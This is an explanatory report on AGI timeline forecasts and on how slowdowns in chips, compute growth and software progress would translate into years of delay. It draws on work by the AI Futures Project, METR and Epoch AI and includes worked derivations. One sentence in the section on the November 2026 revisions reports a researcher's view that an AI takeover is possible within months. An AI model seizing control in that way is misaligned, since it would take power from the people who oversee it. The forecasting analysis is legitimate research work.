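# What could delay AGI into the late 2030s: compute, data, architecture, energy, regulation, technical limits and investment

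## What is being forecast, and the forecasts made in 2025 and since

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do virtually all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Nobody had built one by December 2026. Computer scientists have guessed for decades when it will arrive. Their guesses used to range across the whole century, but in 2025 many were close to 2030. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues noted in *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario of how AGI might arrive, that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted it within five years.

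Dates like these assume that AI development will keep growing. Each year companies spend more money to train AI with more computing power and better methods, and forecasters estimate how long this must continue before AI can do nearly everything. Limits on chip production, electricity or training data could interrupt that growth, as could investors or legislators, and researchers might stop finding better methods. How much an interruption would matter depends on exactly what forecasters expect around 2030 and how confident they are.

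### Which milestone

"AGI" is such a loose term that two people can agree about the future and still give dates for AGI several years apart. The AI Futures Project, the small forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, mostly uses narrower milestones.

The earliest milestone is the automated coder, which the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Next comes the superhuman AI researcher, which must be good at choosing experiments as well as coding them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place it roughly where a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world working without AI. After that comes what the group calls top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, which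 is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's members mean TED-AI when they give a date for "AGI". This is a slightly higher bar than AGI in the ordinary sense, which has to match skilled people rather than the very best.

Automating coding, AI research and other professions could happen years apart because some skills are harder to train than others. Code either passes its tests or fails them, so a company can train a model on millions of coding problems and score every attempt automatically. A choice of research direction can't be scored so quickly. An AI that has mastered AI research still has to become good at law, management and medicine, where somebody may have to collect real-world data. The economist Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with late dates for AGI often dispute how quickly this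 last step will follow. They can accept that AI will soon automate AI research and still expect other fields to take much longer.

Economic definitions give another set of dates. Forecasters can estimate when AI could do 99% of the jobs that people now do remotely, or when its effect on the world will match the Industrial Revolution's. They can also extend a revenue curve, as the AI Futures Project did in its December 2025 post *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The leading AI companies then earned about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project gave this method some weight but acknowledged that it is unclear what level of revenue would count as AGI. Every earlier fast-growing technology sector also eventually leveled off.

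A 2023 survey of AI academics shows how much wording can affect forecasts. The median answer was 2047 for when unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task, but 2116 for when all human occupations would be fully automated. A machine that beats people at every task ought to be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap strongly suggests that most respondents had not thought the question through. Answers also shifted a great deal depending on whether the surveyors named a year and asked for a probability or named a probability and asked for a year. The survey is best treated as a record of what academics said in 2023, not as a current forecast.

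### Compute, software and time horizon

Most serious forecasts track two inputs, training compute and software progress. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Software progress means better algorithms and training methods. It is usually measured by how much less compute is needed each year to reach the same ability. If last year's model could be reproduced today with a third of the operations, software progress is 3x a year.

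Gains in compute and in the efficiency of methods multiply. A company that uses four times the compute with methods three times as efficient gets the effect of twelve times the compute. Forecasters call this product effective compute. It serves as a rough measure of overall capability, as Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

A forecast based on effective compute needs a threshold for how much is enough, and older forecasts took theirs from biology. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain, and arrived at a median of 2050 for AI with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's. (A median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the milestone will have been reached.) A later model by Tom Davidson gave 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved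 faster than Davidson assumed, and with updated inputs the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecasting model instead based its endpoint on a test of real AI systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. The models often succeed on short tasks and rarely on long ones. An AI model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This measures the difficulty of the tasks it can manage by how long they take people, not by how long the AI runs.

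In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. By August, OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for the company's earlier o3 model, according to METR figures collected by a forum user, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 led at around five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, as Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), though the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR was running short of tasks hard enough to tell the best models apart.

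It has since added longer ones. METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. That is faster than the estimates in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), which put the doubling time at about 210 days over the longer run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

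METR's estimate of the doubling time seems more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check could not cover the possibility that METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

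The statistician Fithian (2026) raises a different problem in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early gains were thus easier to achieve than the recent ones, which all lie beyond the 30-minute mark.

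The larger doubt concerns work that nobody can check automatically. METR's update also included tasks that call for judgment, and models did much worse on them. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AGI-level system has to do this sort of work too, and the 27-hour figure does not cover it.

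To turn a horizon into a date, a forecaster has to decide what length is enough. Early in 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person a year. Horizons at 80% are much shorter than at 50% (GPT-5's was 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% figure). If the same ratio holds today, the best public models have an 80% horizon of about five hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is between eight and nine doublings away. Those doublings would take until mid-2029 at the current pace of one every 3.6 months, or until late 2031 at the old pace of one every 210 days. This rough estimate leaves out any further speed-up from AI helping with the research, but it shows that the date depends heavily on the growth rate. Tripling the required horizon to three years, which was Kokotajlo's earlier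 guess, adds only about six months at the current pace.

### The forecasts standing at the end of 2025

In late 2025, an aggregate of questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site, and Manifold, a prediction market, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. People at AI companies tended to expect it sooner, and some at Anthropic and OpenAI named 2027 or 2028. Anthropic predicted early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an outside researcher expects that prediction to be clearly falsified by mid-2027.

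The title of *AI 2027* misled a lot of readers. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, explained on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that 2027 was close to the year they thought most likely. Their medians were later, because AGI could arrive decades after the most likely year but only a couple of years before it. When theforecast was launched in April 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo's median for AGI was then 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

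By the end of the year both forecasts had moved later. About two years of the shift came from giving much less weight in the December model than in its predecessor to AI speeding up AI research before coding is fully automated. Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The model's own median was late 2030 and its 90th percentile was 2062. Lifland moved both later to allow for mistakes in the model and for training data shortages it did not represent. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was around the end of 2029, and he gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

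For AGI itself, Kokotajlo's median was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. A delay of two to four years from Lifland's date would push AGI into the late 2030s, and would hardly have been a surprise given a 90th percentile of 2085 for coding alone. It would take a major setback to delay AGI that long from Kokotajlo's date or the markets'.

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back the date, and in some retellings this became AGI in 2034. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gave 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans, rather than for AGI. The AI Futures Project replied to similar articles, including one in The Guardian under nearly the same headline, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Its main complaint was that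 reporters had mistaken the default display on the model's website, which used Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's view. Some had also compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. The 2034 figure very probably came from the default display. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a delay of two to three years, and no post by the group moves it to 2034.

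### The revisions of 2026

In April 2026 Kokotajlo brought his forecast for the automated coder back from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland brought his back from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons were doubling faster than either had assumed (Kokotajlo now used a doubling time of four months instead of five and a half), and coding agents had become a large business within months. Their median forecasts for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

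In August the group changed its method, with little effect on its forecast dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, were no longer sure that any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, so they instead gave most weight to the trend in how much AI speeds up human programmers.

The big revision came in November 2026. After spending time inside Anthropic, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's own contribution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the estimate on trust. Lifland and Kokotajlo's group took it seriously. Their most aggressive forecast, less than three months old, had given under a 4% chance to an acceleration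 that large by November. In the group's November 10 post, all the contributors said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
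| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | near the start of 2028 | near the start of 2028 |

The April 2026 dates are the January dates minus a year and a half. The last row is an interpretation of the group's 35–65% range, which covers all the authors together.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction that month. Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic study, wrote that a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would find it surprising, though not shocking, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The same post reports that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible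 within six to twelve months. By November 19 the trade press was also covering such views, and Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported on experts who think superintelligence may come as soon as next year. Recent history gives these experts some support, since Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasts of the previous eighteen months had underestimated the pace of progress.

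Tadepalli's reply seems the most useful of the skeptical ones because it again separates the milestones. METR studied how fast AI is automating AI research at one company. That is direct evidence about the superhuman AI researcher, but it is little evidence about whether such a system would soon match top experts at everything else. Anyone who doubted that step in October had no new reason to accept it in November. METR's own results on judgment tasks support the same conclusion. The case for a 2027 or 2028 date is therefore much stronger for automated AI research than for an AGI-level system, and a delay could still occur between the two.

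### As fast as feasible, or as things will really go

The November dates also assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. Before that, the group's supplementary notes implied that its forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, while some of the authors assumed there would be none.

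Forecasts of when AGI will be feasible and forecasts of when it will arrive can differ by a decade. Someone could consistently hold that AGI is feasible by 2028 and that it will come in 2038. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction.

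The condition determines which delays can be added to a published date. These forecasts exclude a pause or a strict licensing law, so the full length of either should be added. Limits on chips, electricity and money are at least partly counted already, because the group's model includes a slowdown in the growth of compute. When the group rebuilt the model in December 2025, lower projections for compute and staff alone moved the date for automated coding back by about a year. A chip shortage would therefore delay AGI beyond the forecast date only to the extent that it is worse than the shortage already in the model.

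At the start of 2026, the forecast dates were 2030 from the markets, the end of 2030 from Kokotajlo and the end of 2031 from the revenue curve, with Lifland's some years later. A median near 2031 is a fair summary of what many forecasters then expected. A delay into the late 2030s, say 2037 to 2039, would be six to eight years from that median and nine to eleven years from the dates forecast in November 2026.

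## How a slowdown is converted into years of delay

Whether an obstacle can delay AGI by six to eight years depends on how much progress it prevents, when it starts and how long it lasts. A chip shortage in 2026 would delay AGI far more than an equally bad one in 2030, when most of the work might already be done. Some obstacles limit the number of chips and others limit how well researchers can use them, so it helps to compare them all using the same simple calculation.

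### The reference case

The calculation measures progress in effective compute. Suppose that at the end of 2025 an AGI-level system needed a million times the effective compute of the best existing models, a gap of six orders of magnitude. Suppose also that training compute grows 4x a year and software progress is 3x a year, so effective compute grows 12x a year.

Since these gains multiply, it is easier to add their logarithms. Growth of 4x a year is 0.60 orders of magnitude (the base-10 logarithm of 4), and growth of 3x is 0.48. Together they add 1.08 orders of magnitude a year. In this reference case, six orders of magnitude take 5.6 years, and AGI arrives in mid-2031.

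The figure of six orders of magnitude for the distance to AGI is an assumption, not a measurement. Its only merit is that it gives a date close to the forecasts that were common at the end of 2025. Five orders of magnitude would give August 2030, and eight would give the middle of 2033. Tom Davidson used a similar method in an earlier report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He guessed that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do a fifth of them, then simulated how long it would take to cover those four orders of magnitude.

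The 3x for software is the less certain of the growth rates. It comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5x to 64x a year. Later estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects them and gives its author's current guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Researchers rarely know how much compute went into a model, and they disagree about how to measure what it can do, so a small change in method can change the estimate a lot.

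A higher figure for software would change the arrival date and also shorten any delay from a problem that affected only compute. With software progress at 10x a year, compute would supply 38% of the progress instead of 56%, and AGI would have to be almost nine orders of magnitude away to arrive in mid-2031. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has a similar mix, with compute growing 2.6x a year until 2029 and software 5x. Together they give 13x a year, almost the same as in the reference case, and the median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is 2032.

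Progress in 2026 was probably faster than any of these rates. OpenAI has published how well 13 of its base models, which have not had any fine-tuning, predict code they have not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This speedup can't be converted directly into orders of magnitude, and it mixes the effects of compute and software. But if the total rate of progress doubled from the end of 2026, roughly the speedup METR estimated for Anthropic, the reference case would give AGI in spring 2029, and slowing all progress by half would delay AGI by 2.3 years instead of 4.6. The figures below use the 2025 rates, so they probably overstate the delays from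 obstacles that appear in 2027 or later.

### Four slowdowns in compute

The table shows the delay, in years, if training compute grows more slowly or stops growing. These figures come from simple arithmetic on the reference case and are not published forecasts.

| What happens to training compute | Delay if software slows in proportion | Delay if software continues at 3x a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
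| Growth falls from 4x to 2x a year at the end of 2025 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| The same fall, but at the end of 2028 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| No growth for two years, then 4x a year again | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| No growth ever again after the end of 2025 | AGI never arrives | 7.0 |

If compute grows 2x a year instead of 4x, it adds 0.30 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.60. If software progress also halves, the combined gain is 0.54 orders of magnitude a year, so six orders of magnitude take 11.1 years instead of 5.6, and AGI arrives at the start of 2037. If software progress continues at its previous rate, the combined gain is 0.78 a year and six orders of magnitude take 7.7 years, a delay of only 2.1 years.

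The later a slowdown of a given severity starts, the less it delays AGI, because it affects only the progress still to come. If all progress runs at half speed, the remaining time doubles, so the delay equals the time that was left. Such a slowdown would cause a delay of 5.6 years if it started at the end of 2025, but 2.6 years if it started at the end of 2028. An obstacle that appears late can still cause a long delay, but it has to be much more severe.

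A two-year freeze in compute growth delays AGI by 1.1 years, the time needed to make up the lost 1.2 orders of magnitude at the normal pace of progress. The delay is the same whenever the freeze happens, provided it ends before AGI would have arrived. Even if software progress also stopped completely, the delay would be only two years. Temporary obstacles therefore can't push the reference case into the late 2030s unless they last for most of a decade or several of them follow one another.

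The delay from a freeze could also shrink afterward if companies catch up. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), the simplest explanation of OpenAI's sudden improvement is that the company failed to scale up pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) for two years, then fixed the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw doesn't claim this is definitely true, but if it is, OpenAI largely made up for a two-year stall in one part of AI development within months. Recovering from a chip shortage would be harder. OpenAI had far more compute by 2026 than when its trouble with pretraining began, but after a shortage, companies would have to build the missing capacity before they could use it.

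### The argument that software slows with compute

The two columns differ by three and a half years for a slowdown that begins immediately. The most important question is therefore how strongly software progress depends on growth in compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a formal argument that it depends almost entirely on compute.

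They use METR's 50% time horizon as the measure of ability and call it Y. It depends on training compute, C, and on a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms, A:

Y = F(AC)

AC is effective compute, and F can be any smooth function. If a company doubles A or doubles C, the horizon lengthens by the same amount. It follows that

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and his coauthors estimate γ at about 0.45. With unchanged methods, then, a training run ten times as large would make the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

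Next they need a rule for how fast algorithms improve. They take it from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to describe how research produces ideas. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the same rule, which economists call a law of motion. Whitfill's version has only one input, experiment compute, or E:

growth of A ∝ E^z / A^b

The exponent z measures the return on experiments. If z were 1, doubling the compute for experiments would double the rate of improvement, and with a smaller z it would raise the rate by less. The exponent b describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. As the algorithms improve, A^b rises, and researchers need more experiments to keep improving them at the same rate.

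Now suppose that experiment compute grows steadily. If A^b rises more slowly than E^z, the ratio rises and software progress speeds up. If A^b rises faster, progress slows down. The growth rate settles where the two rise equally fast, which means that

growth of A = (z/b) × growth of E

In the long run, then, software can grow steadily only if experiment compute does. Whitfill's group also assumes that companies divide their compute between experiments and training in fixed proportions. C and E then both grow at the same rate as total research compute, and the equations combine into

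growth of Y = γ × (1 + z/b) × growth of total compute

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, and compute also grew at a steady rate. Both can be true only if γ stayed constant, which makes F a power law. If γ remains constant in future, as assumed in the middle column of the table, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

Whitfill and colleagues used two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to test whether γ is constant. Each developer trained models of several sizes with nearly the same methods, so within a family compute varies while A does not. If F is a power law, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. A single shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between models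 and benchmarks, across 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute.

The line bent slightly downward for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which is too little for the large ones. After Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this, R² rose to 0.949. They don't regard the result as decisive, because it covers only two model families and they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them.

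The test also leaves out the most important link in the argument, the assumption that algorithms would improve more slowly if companies had less compute for experiments. It holds algorithms fixed and measures only the benefit of larger training runs. The historical record can't show whether the assumption is true either, because compute, spending and the number of researchers all grew quickly between 2019 and 2025, and any of them could explain steady progress in software about equally well.

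### What the proportional model forecasts

To forecast compute for the model, Whitfill and his coauthors used tax filings and Epoch AI data to estimate what OpenAI spent on research compute from 2018 to 2025. They then added OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, which The Information had reported. In these projections, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. A likely reason is that larger data centers take longer to plan and build, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues.

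A slowdown that looks mild on a graph can delay milestones by years. A one-month time horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same horizon arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Models reach the easier milestones before 2028, while compute is still growing quickly. Longer horizons and stricter success rates are delayed more because more of the progress they require happens after that growth slows.

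Whitfill's group also checked what happens if the downward bend in the Llama and Qwen data is real. γ would then fall as training runs get larger, and each further gain in the horizon would need more compute than the last. A curve that allows for this fits the data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. Under that curve, a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two. The main results are too optimistic if returns to compute diminish and too pessimistic if they increase. Such a slight bend adds five years to the delay, which is a good reason not to trust any of these delays to within a year or two.

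Adding researchers to the model changes the result much less. The main version leaves them out, which is obviously unrealistic. In an appendix, Whitfill and his coauthors let software progress depend on both experiment compute and staff, with a weight of about two-thirds on staff. Halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. The effect is small because OpenAI's staff has grown only 1.6x a year, much more slowly than its compute, and because training compute still raises the horizon directly. In the reference case, a 45% slowdown would cause a delay of 4.5 years instead of 5.6.

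The version with staff counts only people as staff, so it excludes what Whitfill's group calls a software-only singularity, in which AI systems do the research and improve software faster and faster without more compute. The forecasts hold only if experiment compute is the main bottleneck, or until AI systems overcome it.

Recent trends already fit the forecasts badly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the doubling time of time horizons since 2024 at 89 days, compared with 109 days on the older set of tasks and seven months in the trend that Whitfill's group extended. METR's November figure was 3.6 months, about half the doubling time in that trend. If horizons could grow only in proportion to compute, compute would have had to start growing about twice as fast. But Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over a year when training compute grew little. Something besides compute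 must have contributed, and the obvious candidates are better training data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with a score).

Faster growth also shortens the forecast delays. A working month is about 167 hours, less than three doublings beyond today's best 50% horizon of 27 hours. At the pace that Kinniment and colleagues estimate, models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability around September 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. A one-month horizon at 80% reliability would follow in about mid-2028, if the 80% horizon is now about five hours. The seven-year delay therefore looks out of date as a forecast for that milestone, but the reasoning behind it still applies to anything models cannot yet do when compute growth slows.

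### How strong the link probably is

Software progress probably depends on compute for another reason besides the need for experiments. Some new methods help large models much more than small ones, so each year's measured gain in efficiency comes partly from the growth of training runs.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments that support this. The researchers trained small models with older and newer methods and compared how much compute each needed. Most innovations helped equally at every size, and together they improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten. The gain from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, with transformers, the kind that modern language models use, grew with compute. The modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolating this trend to 10^23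 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. The move to transformers and a later change in the balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

On these figures, a company that stopped building larger models would also lose much of its apparent software progress. But the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, so the result for 10^23 assumes the curves stay straight for five more orders of magnitude. The experiments also did not test better training data, which may be responsible for much of the recent progress and could help models of any size. They show convincingly that growth in compute has made software progress look faster, but they can't show how large the effect is today.

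The newest evidence suggests a weaker link between compute and progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that AI labor has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running short of compute for experiments. Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest claims about a compute bottleneck, including some made by economists. A bottleneck could still appear later, and the doubling is little evidence about methods that help only at larger scale, because training runs were still growing.

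The AI Futures Project takes a position between the extremes. Based on interviews and surveys, it assumes that ten times as much experiment compute produces about 2.5 times as much research effort. Research effort here means the combined effect of people and computing power on the pace of research. With experiment compute growing about 3x a year and staff about 2x, compute accounts for around 70% of the growth in research effort. The estimates in Whitfill's appendix imply a similar share, about 60% of the growth in software, with compute growing 4x a year. When the project rebuilt its forecasting model, counting experiment compute as well as labor pushed the date for automated coding back by about a year, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

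If compute supplies 60% to 70% of software's growth, halving the growth of compute would eventually reduce software's growth by 30% to 35%. In the reference case, the delay is about four years if the slowdown begins at the end of 2025, and a little under two years if it begins at the end of 2028.

When compute growth slows, software progress slows only gradually, because researchers still have ideas to pursue and all the chips they had before. Under the law of motion, the rate of software progress falls about halfway to its new level in the time that research effort takes to double. Whitfill's group estimates that this takes months, since compute grows so quickly. But if compute only doubles each year and ten times the compute gives 2.5 times the effort, research effort takes two and a half years to double. Allowing for this gradual slowdown would reduce the 5.6 years in the table to about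 4.5, and the 2.6 years to about 1.7.

Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) also predicts that a slowdown in AI progress would lag a slowdown in compute by perhaps two to three years. If progress kept its old pace for two years and then halved, the delay would be only 3.6 years for a slowdown at the end of 2025 and 0.6 years for one at the end of 2028, which would hardly have time to take effect. If progress depends only partly on compute and there is some lag, a fair guess is a delay of three to four years if compute growth halves at the end of 2025 and about a year and a half if it halves at the end of 2028.

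The AI Futures Project's model is also sensitive to when a slowdown starts. With settings that put the automated coder in early 2030, stopping all growth in training and experiment compute at the start of 2027 delays it by about nine years, to 2039. Stopping growth at the start of 2029 delays it by only about one year, to March 2031. The later stop causes less delay because most of the necessary progress has already happened by 2029, and the missing experiments have less time to slow software progress.

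Late-2030s dates are harder to get from METR's simpler model. Its dates move later mainly if ideas get harder to find or AI needs larger gains in efficiency to take over more of the research. If ideas get harder to find almost as fast as the model's range allows, the median date moves only to 2034. Both factors have to be near their worst for dates after 2036. METR therefore expects any reasonable model to forecast superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless somebody deliberately slows AI development or progress stalls. For progress to stall, compute and staff would have to grow more slowly from around 2030, with no breakthrough in architecture and no useful new way for companies to spend their resources.

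### A sudden tenfold cut

A company could also lose compute that it already has. In simulations with an adapted version of the AI Futures Project's model, cutting a company's compute for training, experiments and automated researchers to a tenth makes progress about six times slower than if its compute stayed at its present level. That is the median estimate, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8 times. A milestone that would have taken the company one year without any new chips would instead take about six.

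The answer differs from ten because the slowed company spends longer on research before it reaches each level of ability, so it has better software by then. A short derivation gives the size of the effect.

Let X be all the effective compute that has gone into a company's models so far, T the number of operations it can spend on training each year, and A its software efficiency. In a year the company adds T × A to X, so

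growth of X = TA/X

When T stays fixed, the growth rate of X settles at the growth rate of A. If A is growing faster than X, TA/X rises and X grows faster, and if A is growing more slowly, X's growth slows. The growth of A still follows the law of motion E^z/A^b.

Now compare two companies at the same X. One has its full compute. The other has k times less of everything, and its progress is N times slower. The second company's T is k times smaller, but its growth rate is only N times smaller, so its software must be k/N times as good. The law of motion gives another expression for N. Having k times less compute for experiments slows the second company's research by a factor of k^z. Its better software means that the easy ideas are already gone, which slows it by a further (k/N)^b. Therefore

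N = k^z × (k/N)^b

and solving for N gives

N = k^((z+b)/(1+b))

If ten times the compute gives 2.5 times the research effort, z is about 0.4. With b at 1.7, the exponent is 2.1/2.7, or 0.78, and a tenfold cut in compute makes progress about six times slower. When the slowed company reaches a given level of ability, its software is about 1.7 times as good as its rival's was at that level. If ideas got harder extremely fast (a very large b), better software would not help and progress would be the full ten times slower. If ideas got no harder at all, the slowdown would be 10^0.4, or 2.5 times.

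Most of the uncertainty in the simulations comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. The central figure seems fairly robust, however. METR's simpler model uses quite different numbers, with z at about 0.7 and b at about 0.65 in the middle of its ranges. Putting those values into the same formula gives progress that is about 6.5 times slower.

The derivation applies the cut to the operations the company can perform each year, not to the total it has already accumulated. Suppose a company has used 100 units of compute on training and was about to use another 100 this year. After a tenfold cut, it can use only 10 this year, but it still has the model it trained with the first 100. Dividing the whole total by ten would overestimate the damage, because it would imply that the company's best existing AI immediately became worse.

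The opposite mistake is to keep the full total and multiply all of it by each improvement in software. If researchers double the efficiency of training, this year's 10 units count as 20, but the old 100 still count as 100 because nobody has repeated that training with the new method. Counting them as 200 would make the cut look much too mild, because software would appear to improve the company's AI at nearly the old rate with hardly any new training.

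The reference case simply multiplies compute by software. That is reasonable while both grow smoothly, because the latest year's training then makes up most of the total. The method fails only when compute falls suddenly.

Even the sixfold estimate may be too low. The simulations assume one continuous training run in which nothing is wasted, but companies sometimes have to start again with a new architecture, which would take far longer with a tenth of the compute. The slowdown is also tenfold just after the cut and eases to sixfold only as software improves. If the cut comes two years before the automated coder, when human researchers still do much of the work, the median slowdown is somewhat smaller, closer to fivefold.

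The length of the delay depends mainly on how long the cut lasts. In the reference case, software alone would provide 0.48 orders of magnitude a year if compute stayed constant. A company that lost nine-tenths of its compute would get a sixth of that, or 0.08 a year. If it got the compute back after two years, it would have gained 0.16 orders of magnitude instead of 2.16, a delay of about 1.9 years. A two-year freeze in compute growth would cause a delay of 1.1 years. To delay AGI by six years, a tenfold cut would have to last about six and a half.

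## Chip supply and the growth of computing power

A shortage of AI chips is the most direct way compute growth could slow. In the reference case, training compute grows 4x a year, which is slightly cautious. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 5, 2026) gives 5x a year for leading language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The total computing power of the AI chips that companies buy each quarter has grown much more slowly, at 2.5x a year since 2024. AI developers made up the difference by training for longer and getting a larger share of the world's chips, but neither can continue indefinitely.

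### What has driven the growth

The compute in a training run equals the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the length of the run. Since 2018, most of the growth has come from using more chips at once, followed by longer runs and then better chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025.

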